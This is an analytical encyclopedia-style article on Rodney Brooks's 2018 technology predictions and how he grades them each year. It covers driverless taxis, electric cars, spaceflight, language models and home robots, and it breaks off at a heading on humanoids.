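# Rodney Brooks's Predictions Scorecard

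## What Brooks predicted in 2018 and how he scores it

Rodney Brooks's Predictions Scorecard is a series of yearly blog posts in which the roboticist scores his own forecasts about technology. He published the forecasts on 1 January 2018 in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), which sets them out in three tables: one on self-driving cars (with electric and flying cars), one on robotics, artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning, and one on space travel. Each row gives an event and at least one year for it. Brooks promised to review the tables every New Year's Day until 2050, and he has posted a scorecard each January since 2019.

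Brooks has spent his career building robots and running laboratories and companies that build them. According to a biography by the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984, directed its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003, and then, until 2007, led the larger laboratory that absorbed it. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner; Rethink Robotics, which sold robots with arms to factories; and Robust.AI, whose mobile robots work in warehouses. This career gives him both knowledge of the field and a stake in it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) answered "Probably not" when he asked himself whether he could be unbiased after 45 years of working in the field.

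Brooks's main complaint in 2018 was that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making what he considered wild predictions about AI without being held responsible when they were wrong. He thought these predictions went wrong because people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works, a mistake he had already listed as the last of seven "deadly sins" of predicting the future of AI. Brooks (2020) later described his aim as slowing down expectations, both the fears (truck drivers about to lose their jobs) and the hopes (a safe haven on Mars). He calls himself a techno-realist. He chose a span of 32 years because he would be 95 at the end of it and, he suspected, too exhausted to go on arguing.

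### The rule of thumb

Brooks chose his dates using a rough rule based on how far a technology has already been developed. If nobody has demonstrated it even in the laboratory, it is a very long way off, although the physics may allow it. If there are only prototypes, it is still a long way off. If versions of it are already in use at scale and most of the remaining work is evolutionary, it may happen before too long. Even then, people have to want it, and engineers' enthusiasm will not make up for a lack of demand.

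Electric cars are at the easy end of this scale. Manufacturers have mass-produced cars for more than a century, so a company building electric ones can use existing designs for brakes, wheels, seats and windscreen wipers, and hire people who know how to make them. Brooks puts reusable rockets in the same class. Germany built 5,200 liquid-fueled V-2 rockets in two years during the Second World War, and engineers have since developed more than twenty families of liquid-fueled rockets. Machines were landing on jet thrust in the 1950s, and astronauts landed on the Moon using a rocket engine in 1969. The grid fins that steer a returning SpaceX Falcon booster are based on Russian theoretical work from the 1950s. Brooks grants that building electric cars or reusable rockets is brave and inventive, but the builders start with known solutions to many of their problems.

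The hyperloop, a scheme for sending passenger capsules through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, had no such predecessors, and no one had demonstrated anything close to it. Brooks lists the mundane problems that remained to be solved: life support inside the capsule, stations that non-stopping capsules can pass safely, a procedure for a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest stop, communications through a metal shell, earthquake protection, and insurance. He predicted that no regular service would run between two cities before 2050.

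Several rows of the tables apply the rule. For a robot that can get around almost any US home, Brooks predicted no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. He allowed only two years between demonstration and deployment for a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, because Google Home and Amazon Echo speakers already offered a platform for it.

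He also described a case in which his own method would have failed. The original internet protocol, IPv4, has room for only about four billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that the world would run out. By 1996 they had defined a successor with far more room, IPv6, and there was no technical obstacle to adopting it. Brooks wrote that his usual considerations (how fast equipment wears out, how mature the solution is, how badly people need it) would have led him to expect universal IPv6 by about 2010. In 2010, however, the target for completing the switch was 2012, and in 2014 about 99% of network traffic still used IPv4. At the end of 2017, the share of IPv6 ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks (2025) reported that IPv4 still carried over half the traffic in 2024.

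So the rule can be wrong by decades, and in this example it is too optimistic. That makes it better for setting the earliest plausible date for something than for predicting the year it will happen, and most of the dates in the tables are earliest plausible dates.

### Labels and colors

Brooks attached one of these labels to nearly every date:

- NET ("no earlier than"): the event will not happen before the stated year.
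- BY: the event will have happened by the stated year.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime"): the event will not happen before 1 January 2050.

Some rows pair a NET with a BY and so mark out a window.

Brooks promised to be precise about the events he was predicting, while admitting that real precision was almost impossible. Some of his definitions are more precise than others. A flying car has to go anywhere a car can go, and a person in office clothes, with a few hours of training and no pilot's license, has to be able to take it on a 100-mile trip that is largely in the air. Electric cars have to reach 30% of US car sales. But another prediction is about when venture capitalists will "figure out" something about their investments, and Brooks conceded that nobody would know exactly when that happened. He wrote above the table that his milestones for driverless vehicles meant sustainable businesses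 and not demonstrations, but only one row, on a "(profitable)" parking garage, repeats that condition. Because Brooks judges his own predictions, the looser definitions leave a good deal to his discretion.

Brooks (2019) began to color the dates a year later. Green means that he was right. He had predicted that a private company would launch people on a suborbital flight (a short hop into space and back) BY 2018, and that date turned green because Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December 2018. A red that he calls "Tomato" means that he was too pessimistic and the event came sooner than he predicted. The first red date was for his prediction that venture capitalists would realize NET 2021 that a company needs more than "X + Deep Learning" (the use of neural networks with many layers) to pay off. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, conceded that many of them had already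 seen through the hype, and blamed his mistake on his frustration with investors when he wrote the entry.

Blue means a prediction was too optimistic, and it comes in two shades. Deep blue is for a BY date that passes without the event. Brooks had predicted that two different companies would launch people into orbit on US boosters BY 2022. SpaceX did it in 2020, but Boeing still had not by the end of 2022, so *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) colored the prediction deep blue, the first to be marked that way. Light blue is for a NET date that has already turned green when the event still hasn't happened. In January 2021 Brooks called himself "technically correct" about a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars, which he had dated NET 2021. A year later he changed the color to light blue because no one seemed to be working on such a lane.

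Brooks grades a prediction the same way whatever caused the delay. When Covid disrupted 2020, he refused to let more optimistic forecasters use the pandemic as an excuse, arguing that his predictions are about unexpected events having more effect than other people allow for. By the same logic, a "no earlier than" (NET) date is also marked green when the delay happens because investors lose interest or nobody tries.

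### The kinds of claim in the tables

The original tables have 43 rows and 53 dates, because some rows carry more than one.

| Table | Rows | NET | BY | NIML | No label | All dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 18 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Robotics, AI and machine learning | 14 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Space travel | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 43 | 36 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 53 |

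The date without a label is the one for deployed conversational agents, where Brooks wrote just "2025".

The NET and NIML dates together come to 42 of the 53, or about four in five, and only early arrival can refute them. Lateness can count against the ten BY dates and perhaps the unlabeled one. Three of the ten BY dates concern what academics and journalists would say about the limits of deep learning, and one of those, BY 2017, had already fallen due on the day Brooks published it. ("Oh, this is already happening," he noted beside it.)

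A NET date therefore stays "accurate" even if the event comes very late or never happens. Brooks acknowledges this. In January 2022 he marked his forecast for the first driverless taxi service as correct, but said in the same comment that it was probably "wildly optimistic". He had also predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizable area, and in July 2026 he wrote, "I was overly optimistic and so my prediction of NET 2027 is safe". He expects to check off his dates for people on Mars as "not wrong" in the 2030s, although he now thinks he fell for the hype when he chose them. He asked whether he deserved any credit for saying that the freeway lane and a garage where cars would park themselves would not happen soon, since no one was working on them.

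Many of the NET dates carried some risk when Brooks made them, because they contradicted published schedules. SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks predicted NET 2026. The latest date given for flying two paying customers around the Moon was the end of 2018, and he predicted NET 2020. In such cases a green mark shows that the published schedule was too fast, which was his point, but it doesn't show how accurate his own year was. The light blue color could partly show this, but Brooks said only that he "may" use it, and he set no number of years after which a green date must change.

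### How the rules changed

Brooks has left the 2018 post unchanged, including its typos. Each January he copied the tables into a new post and added dated comments in a fourth column. By 2023 that column had grown very long, so Brooks (2024) removed most of the old comments and pointed readers to the previous year's edition.

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that he had not changed any text in the first three columns since 2018, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats this. The claim is not quite right, because he corrected a typo in one row in 2019, as he said at the time, and one date has also changed. The prediction for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day, is dated NET 2022 in the original post and the scorecards of 2019, 2020 and 2021, but NET 2021 in every scorecard from January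 2022 onward. Brooks's comment on the entry that January does not mention the new date. The change did not affect the grade. He marked the prediction correct that day because he judged that no such service had yet run "in any meaningful way", and the two dates would give different grades only if such a service had first appeared during 2021.

Brooks made a more consequential change in January 2025, when he introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers things that seem to have arrived early but in his view differ from what their promoters promised, mostly because humans still help behind the scenes. He applied it to a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, which he had dated NET 2032. By then Waymo, the Google-owned taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but with remote staff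 assisting the cars. Under the 2019 rules, an early arrival is marked red. Brooks can fairly say he anticipated the dispute. In 2018 he predicted that people would claim his events had already happened, and in January 2019, in a comment on a neighboring row, he ruled out cars with a human "even operating it remotely". But he did not mention remote help in the 2018 wording of the taxi rows. Because the new category covers only things that seem to have come early, its only effect on the record is to replace red marks.

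The tables themselves went in July 2026. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, explained that the remaining dates were getting sparse and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. Before retiring the tables he graded seven more dates ahead of time. He had done this before, as in January 2019, when he called the Moon trip a year early because SpaceX had switched to a different rocket and a later date. Six of the seven are NET dates, which he marked accurate:

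- driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities (NET 2028)
- a robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help (NET 2028)
- a deployed robot that carries packages from the vehicle into the house (NET 2028)
- the ban on human drivers in part of a major city (NET 2027)
- electric cars at 30% of US sales (NET 2027)
- regular orbital flights for paying customers (NET 2027)

The three NET 2028 dates were still about eighteen months away, so a surprise in 2027 could prove them wrong. The seventh date is a BY date. Brooks had expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week BY 2026, but Virgin Galactic has not flown since June 2024 and Blue Origin paused its program in January 2026. He introduces the spaceflight grades by saying that events had proved both of his predictions correct. A few paragraphs later, he concludes that he was too optimistic about this one, which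 is the verdict that fits his rules.

Nineteen dates remained open. Twelve are NET ("no earlier than") and five are NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Only the other two could still prove wrong because something happens too late: the ban on human drivers BY 2031, which Brooks says is in "grave danger", and generally available dexterous robot hands BY 2040.

Brooks still intends to post every January and to revisit each old prediction when its year arrives. The shortened tables of July 2026 give only the events, dates and colors, so readers have to consult the yearly posts for the reasons behind earlier grades. He will also track five newer predictions for the decade to 1 January 2036, on quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and large language models (the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT). These have no separate dates within the decade, and some have no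 clear threshold. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands" but gives no test for judging this.

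## Driverless taxis, electric cars and spaceflight

In 2018 Brooks expected driverless taxis to arrive in stages. Companies would begin in one major US city no earlier than (NET) 2022, with marked stops like those for buses and service limited by weather and time of day. They would cover larger areas in ten major cities NET 2025 and reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities NET 2028. A taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even in just part of one major city, would take until at least 2032. He thought cities would help by setting aside lanes and zones for the cars, and that operators might need paid human drivers for part of the day for quite a while.

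Companies did not follow this order. In San Francisco, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise skipped the marked stops and let people use an app to call cars to ordinary streets. A single service could therefore count toward both the NET 2022 and NET 2032 predictions.

| Service | Date in 2018 | Result | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One major city, with marked stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Accurate (January 2022) | Waymo open to the public in a Phoenix suburb, with remote staff |
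| Ten major cities | NET 2025 | Not reached by January 2025, so the date held | Waymo in three cities |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Accurate (July 2026, ahead of time) | Waymo aiming for ten cities by the end of 2026 |
| Any pick-up and drop-off point in one major city | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing (January 2025) | Waymo running a similar service in San Francisco |

### Waymo near Phoenix

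In 2019 Waymo began carrying passengers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody at the wheel. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, gave several reasons for not counting this as a driverless taxi service. Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the US. Waymo accepted only riders it had already approved, about 1,500 a month, and forbade them to talk about anything that went wrong. A remote safety driver watched every ride, and the taxis did not run in the rain.

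Waymo opened the service to the public in October 2020. Brooks still refused to count it in January 2021, now mainly because of the remote staff. Waymo acknowledged that it had "remote overseers" but would not say how many cars each of them watched, so outsiders could not rule out that every taxi still needed its own employee.

If Brooks had counted the October 2020 service, it would have come more than a year before 2022 and made his prediction too pessimistic. One of his reasons for excluding it, the rain, was irrelevant because the prediction itself allowed for limits on weather. It is also unclear whether the remote staff were safety drivers. Brad Templeton, who blogs about self-driving cars, wrote in a January 2020 comment under *Robocars 2019 Year In Review* that the cars used their link to Waymo's operations center to resolve complex problems and not for safety. But in 2018 Brooks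 had specified a major city and a sustainable business, and the Chandler service met neither condition, which is enough to exclude it even if the remote staff were not safety drivers.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In May 2022 Brooks took three Cruise rides in one evening. The service ran from about 10:30 p.m. to 5 a.m. in good weather, with roughly 32 cars, and avoided the most crowded parts of the city. The cars made three right turns to avoid a difficult left, and trips took about twice as long as with a human driver. Brooks still called it "a truly driverless taxi service" in January 2023. By that description, something very close to the restricted service he had predicted arrived in 2022, the earliest year he had allowed in his original post.

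Brooks went on to take almost 40 rides, all with the driver's seat empty (*Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*, 2023). On one of them, in October 2023, the car froze in an intersection in the path of an oncoming vehicle. The other driver slowed down in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Brooks rushed out his account of the ride a few days later because Cruise had just lost permission to run driverless taxis in the city (*Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part II*, 2023). At that point he still called the taxis "driverless".

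He stopped using it in January 2024. By then Cruise had admitted that remote staff intervened a few percent of the time, and Brooks assumed the same was true of Waymo unless the company clearly denied it. He wrote that people might think a driverless taxi service had come to San Francisco in 2023, "but it didn't". The grade for the restricted service stayed the same, since 2022 was not too early for it. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024 after spending $10 billion over nearly a decade. One of Cruise's cars had hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the person about 20 feet.

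### Waymo and its human helpers

Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024, and its cars were all over San Francisco. Brooks put the service under "hemming and hawing" because people were still helping the cars.

These people give advice that overrides some of the car's decisions, such as telling it to change lanes and go around a truck that is not going to move, but they do not steer, brake or accelerate remotely. Brooks thinks he saw this happen in November 2025, when an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while he stood in its way. The car waited, turned partway uphill, paused, and drove off. He inferred that someone had picked a spot on the road for it to go to and that the car then planned its own route.

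Waymo's own account fits this description. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and many Waymos stopped and blocked intersections. In a statement quoted by Brooks, the company said its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that staff fell behind and some cars had to wait. Waymo promised a software update to let the cars proceed "more decisively". In this account, staff give remote advice by confirming a decision, while the car does all the driving.

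Brooks concluded that Waymo did not have enough people on duty. The power cut supports his view that the cars depend on human helpers, because some cars that couldn't get an answer to their requests stayed where they were. It doesn't show how often the cars need help in normal conditions. In the passage he quotes, Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were.

Waymo also uses an app called Honk to pay people about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In a taxi or an Uber, the driver would close it. Brooks considers such costs important because the point of removing the driver was to make rides much cheaper. He also wonders whether the helpers and the phone network would be available after a big earthquake, when much of the fleet might need help at once.

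### Did Brooks move the goalposts?

In an online discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, a commenter called sashank_1509 complained that Brooks's bar was so "broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing Waymo did would qualify. Brooks had cited reports that the cars get help every one to two miles. The commenter had heard that they go more than 100 miles between interventions, and doubted that even 1,000 would satisfy Brooks. Waymo does not publish how often its cars get help.

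In 2018 Brooks described the NET 2032 service as doing what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do, and didn't mention remote help. He knew that companies used such help. In the comments on the post, a reader described delivery robots whose operators take control remotely in difficult situations. Brooks replied that the robots would be very useful for many people, and his only objection was that some customers would be unable to carry their packages up the front steps.

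In January 2019 Brooks ruled out remote operation, which most naturally means remote driving. He went further in January 2021, when he listed nine questions for reporters to ask about any "driverless" car. One was whether a remote person could intervene, even just to stop the car or set a waypoint to get it unstuck. That covers the kind of advice Waymo's staff give. A year later he maintained that "self driving" had always meant no one in the loop, including at a company office. He may have had this in mind in 2018, but he did not write it down then, so he added the condition after making the prediction. He had still spelled it out four years before he needed it for Waymo in San Francisco.

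Brooks has a better argument in his prediction's original wording, which requires "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations. Waymo chooses where to pick him up and sometimes drops him half a block from his house, even in the rain, and he can't change the spot. He could argue from this alone that the service he predicted for no earlier than 2032 has not quite arrived. He made the point in January 2025, but only after discussing the remote staff.

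In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his standard for the 50-city prediction by agreeing to count services with remote help, excluding only those with a safety driver in a front seat. This made it easier to prove him wrong, but no company was close to 50 cities. He did not relax the standard for the NET 2032 service, where doing so might have earned him a red mark. If remote help is acceptable in both cases, he was right about how slowly driverless taxis would spread between cities but, apart from the pick-up points, too pessimistic about how soon they would work well in one.

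### How far the taxis have spread

At the end of 2025 Waymo operated in five US cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It had announced five more for 2026 (Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando), and in July 2026 Brooks believed it would reach ten. It would then have to add 40 in 2027 to beat his date. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July they caused traffic jams lasting hours in the north of San Francisco.

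A driverless taxi service in ten cities by the end of 2026 would be close to Brooks's predicted date of "no earlier than 2025", if remote help is acceptable. In January 2025, Brooks wrote that the ten-city service was unlikely before 2050. He was thinking of Tesla owners hiring out their own cars as robotaxis, because the prediction says the cars are "also used with drivers at other times". In 2018, however, he had explained that phrase as taxi services hiring human drivers for some hours.

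Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, served small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in 2025. By July 2026 it had expanded in San Francisco but, according to Brooks, was "still not really available to the public". Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted in April 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat all that existed at the end of 2020, and there were none.

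### The executives' forecasts

Separately from the predictions in his tables, Brooks keeps a chart of forecasts by car and technology executives, which he copied from a website in March 2017. In January 2026 he reported that 18 of the 20 forecasts had reached their target dates and that none had come true, even late. His totals have varied (he counted 21 forecasts in January 2021 and 23 a year later), but none of these counts includes a success. In January 2024, when he counted 17 misses out of 17, Brooks wrote that he was "batting 17 out of 17" because he had not believed any of the forecasts in 2018.

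Brooks's definition of "driverless" makes little difference to some of these results. Audi's fully autonomous car did not appear by 2017, nor Jaguar Land Rover's by 2024. The definition matters more for forecasts that a taxi service could satisfy. Someone who counts cars with remote help as driverless could say that Waymo fulfilled such a forecast late, though Brooks would disagree. It would be harder to argue that Waymo did so on time, because most of the forecasts were for 2021 or earlier, when Waymo had little more than its small service in Chandler. So the chart is good evidence that the industry's schedules were far too fast, but weaker evidence that nothing the executives promised has happened since.

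### Electric and flying cars

Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and told a reader in 2018 that hybrids did not count. Many people on social media called him too pessimistic. The share rose from 1.7% in 2020 to 6% in the third quarter of 2022, when sales were growing by 68% a year. Brooks calculated that at this rate the share would be 28% in 2025, and began to think that his critics might be right.

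Growth then slowed. The share stayed between 7% and 9% from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2025. It jumped to a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, because a federal tax credit was about to end, and then fell. For 2025 as a whole it was under 8.5%. In July 2026 Brooks thought high gasoline prices might add a percentage point or two, but many manufacturers had cut production. He now considers even 2027 "probably wildly optimistic".

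Brooks used electric cars as an example of an easy technology, and he attributes their slow growth mainly to problems for owners rather than difficulty building the cars. City dwellers without their own parking have trouble charging them, and the heavy cars wear out tires quickly. In Norway, which taxes purchases of gasoline cars, 89% of the cars sold in 2024 were fully electric.

Brooks's main prediction about flying cars, that any US resident with enough money can buy one, is dated NET 2036 and is still open. Companies now use "flying car" for electric helicopters that cannot drive on roads, but Brooks's definition is so detailed that it leaves little room for a dispute like the one over Waymo. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried a one-seat aircraft called the Pivotal Helix needed seven days of training instead of a few hours, and wore a flight suit instead of office clothes in case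 he vomited.

### Spaceflight

When Brooks made his predictions, SpaceX and Boeing both planned to launch astronauts in 2018. He predicted that the next crewed launch on a US rocket would come between 2019 and 2021, and SpaceX launched two crews in 2020. The launch could have come before or after his range, so this success counts for more than most of his green marks.

Brooks was too optimistic about the second company, which he expected to launch a crew BY 2022. Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, about eighteen months after that deadline (Brooks calls it three years). The capsule then developed problems and returned without them. The astronauts had planned to stay for a week, but came home on a SpaceX craft nine months later than planned.

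His other prediction that proved too optimistic was more than one suborbital tourist flight a week BY 2026. Blue Origin flew seven times in 2025, more than double its previous best, and said it was aiming for weekly flights. In early January 2026, Brooks thought this could happen by 2028. At the end of the month, the company paused the program for two years to concentrate on landing astronauts on the Moon. NASA had recently reopened a contract for that work to competition.

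Brooks predicted that cargo would land on Mars no earlier than 2026. That prediction held, but Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing for such trips, had not reached orbit by January 2026. He also predicted that people would use such cargo on Mars no earlier than 2032 and that a permanent colony would exist no earlier than 2036, but he now doubts that anyone will land there before 2040 and expects no settlement before 2050.

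The growth in launches of Falcon 9, SpaceX's older rocket, surprised Brooks. It had flown 46 times in the eight years before his predictions and 582 times in total by January 2026, an average increase in the running total of about 37% a year. Only five of the first 46 launches reused a booster, whereas a typical booster now flies more than 20 times. Brooks had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so this didn't lower his score, and he had already classed reusable rockets as an easy technology. About half of the launches since 2018 have been for SpaceX itself, largely to put up its Starlink internet satellites. The number of people going into orbit has not grown in the same way. It was 30 in 2021 and 28 in both 2024 and 2025.

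## Language models and household robots

Of the 14 rows in Brooks's table on robotics, AI and machine learning, six are about what people would say or think about AI, and eight are about what machines would be able to do. Brooks has already graded all six rows about opinion and counts himself right on all but the one about venture capitalists.

### The next big thing

Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He did not know what it would be, but wrote that someone was already working on it and papers about it existed. In January 2024 he claimed victory, identifying large language models (LLMs) as the next big thing and *Attention Is All You Need*, published in 2017, as the key paper. The paper introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times also treated the prediction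 as fulfilled.

Brooks was only just right about the date. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, and his grade depends on his judgment that it was "in the public mind" that December but became the big thing only during 2023. He admitted he had been a little lucky.

A more serious objection is that LLMs are deep learning. They are neural networks with far more layers than the image-recognition networks that made the method famous in 2012. In August 2026, Brooks also presented LLMs as the latest result of a single sixty-year line of research that includes the deep learning of 2012. If so, LLMs were not "beyond deep learning", though they were certainly big.

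Brooks's best defense is his January 2018 reply to Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, who had commented under the original post that the general idea of deep learning was "simply not going away". Brooks replied that he had not meant to suggest it would. He said the techniques were here to stay, but the hype around them would burst. In a few years there would be a new "poster child" for the power of AI, and applicants to the top graduate schools would mention it more often than deep learning.

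This reply justifies most of the score. LLMs clearly became the new poster child, and Brooks explained what he meant within days of making the prediction, long before he needed to. But he also told LeCun that the new hype bubble would form around "something different", and the LLM boom grew out of deep learning without the old bubble bursting first. His reading also makes the prediction easier to fulfill, since AI has had a series of poster children and he allowed five years for the next one. He was right about how the field's attention shifts, which is less impressive than foreseeing a new technology.

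Brooks did not foresee that LLMs would be the next big thing, even after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In January 2021 he saw no real candidates, and he called GPT-3 a "mirage" whose ramblings would keep it out of any serious product. When a reader objected, he answered that neither GPT-3 nor transformers would have significant or sustained long-term impact. He expected them to be classed with Deep Blue and Watson, IBM's champions at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, rather than with lasting ideas such as backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. He promised to admit it if he turned out to be wrong.

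Three years later Brooks cited the transformer paper as evidence that he had been right, without mentioning that he had dismissed transformers. In January 2026 he conceded that he "had no idea it would be LLMs". The dismissal was probably his worst forecast about AI, but it doesn't affect his score because he made it in a comment and not in the tables.

### What the press would say

Brooks predicted that the popular press would start running stories that "the era of Deep Learning is over" BY 2020. In January 2020 he thought reporters had not quite got there. A year later he decided that they had, because outlets such as *The Economist* accepted that deep learning had been oversold. The grade is generous, since the headline he cited, "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in", is about disappointment with AI rather than the end of an era. Any grade for this prediction also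 measures only what journalists wrote, and deep learning itself was about to have its greatest success.

He had less trouble with two similar predictions, that academics would discuss the limits of deep learning BY 2017 and the technical press BY 2018. In January 2019 he linked to papers and articles discussing them. He also predicted that, NET 2022, the press and researchers would stop treating the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) and Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics as measures of progress. In January 2024 he decided that this had happened, because the Turing test was largely missing from coverage of ChatGPT, but he did not mention Asimov.

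### An assistant that remembers

Brooks expected a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not fall into recognizable patterns. He predicted a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and dated the deployed version 2025. In January 2024 he gave himself half credit. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not repeat itself in obvious ways, but it had no memory beyond the current conversation. In January 2026 he marked the prediction as too optimistic. He thought an LLM would need some kind of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

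Assistants already had a version of the memory Brooks described. OpenAI began letting ChatGPT save facts about its users in 2024, and in April 2025 it extended the feature so that the assistant could draw on their past conversations. The feature does not change the underlying model, so it would not satisfy everything Brooks asked for in 2026. But in 2018 he asked only for long-term context, and an assistant that can use what someone told it months ago arguably has that. Brooks may have been too hard on himself here by applying a stricter definition that kept him from claiming a success, although his stricter definition in the Waymo case had spared him a possible red mark.

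### "Point solutions"

Below the 2018 table, Brooks wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", with no general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things. He also thought the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and had no real ideas for getting to 5%. He admitted he had made up these percentages and might have inflated them by a factor of ten or more.

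By late 2026 AI models could do many kinds of intellectual work. In October OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One model produced all of it after trying about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Models also often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

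These results are strong evidence against Brooks's claim about point solutions, at least for work that people do on a computer. Companies now sell general models that can write proofs, programs and reports, whereas he expected a separate system for each kind of task. His remark about the lack of ideas also looks wrong now, because the transformer paper had come out six months earlier. The "1%" is harder to judge because he never said how to measure it.

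None of the dated predictions is about mathematics, programming or office work, so the results don't affect them. The results also provide little evidence about physical ability, which Brooks had included in his 1%.

Three further predictions compare machines with animals and children. Brooks predicted an AI system with "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse NET 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog NET 2048. He predicted that a robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans would not appear in his lifetime (NIML). He gave no test for any of them. One reader pointed out in 2018 that the word "seems" allows developers to take shortcuts, and expected robots to offer a pet-like experience within five years. The mouse prediction may be disputed first, because Brooks explained an ongoing existence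 as one in which no day repeats another, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations already has a little of this.

### Robots in the home

Brooks's predictions about robots have been much more accurate. His 2018 table has four rows on robots that handle objects or work in and around the home.

| Robot | Dates in 2018 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demo, according to Brooks; product dates open |
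| Gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Accurate (ahead of time) |
| Carries a package from the vehicle into the house | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No demo, according to Brooks; deployment date accurate (ahead of time) |
| Dexterous hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |

Steps are the main obstacle to getting around a home. In January 2026 Brooks praised Amazon's Astro robot and a vacuum cleaner from the company Matic for navigating a house, but neither can climb a step. He does not count small four-legged robots, because they flail their legs too fast to be safe near children and cannot do anything useful once they arrive. In July Brooks complained that the "homes" in humanoid companies' videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people. He wrote that his dates for the two products were "in real danger". A late product cannot prove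 a NET ("no earlier than") date wrong, so he meant that the products will probably come much later.

Brooks wanted a robot that could help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. By July 2026 he had not seen a robot do even one of these reliably. Such a robot has to support a person who leans on it and adjust as the person moves, and he thinks today's robots cannot sense or control force well enough to do this safely. He had expected governments to fund the basic research as populations aged, and says he was "way too optimistic" about that.

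The package prediction has the clearest test. In the January 2021 comments, a reader asked about a Ford video in which a two-legged robot climbs out of a van and delivers a package. Brooks replied that it was a concept film and no more a laboratory demonstration than *Star Trek* is a demonstration of warp drive. He then listed what a real demonstration would require. The van has to park in a suitable place. The robot has to get out without falling, choose where to leave the package, plan a route, deal with dogs and people on the way, and, if it falls, get up again with the package. He thought only the route planning might be possible that year. Because he published the list in advance, others can use it to check any robot that a company presents as a success.

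Brooks has no such test for dexterous hands. When a reader asked in 2018 how he would define them, he joked that he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Suction cups have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles since 2018, but Brooks sees very slow progress in hands with jointed fingers.

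In January 2025 Brooks wrote that robots need at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they work 99.9% of the time at low cost. In 2018 he had allowed only four years for home navigation to go from a demonstration to an expensive product, and three years for package delivery.

### The argument over humanoids

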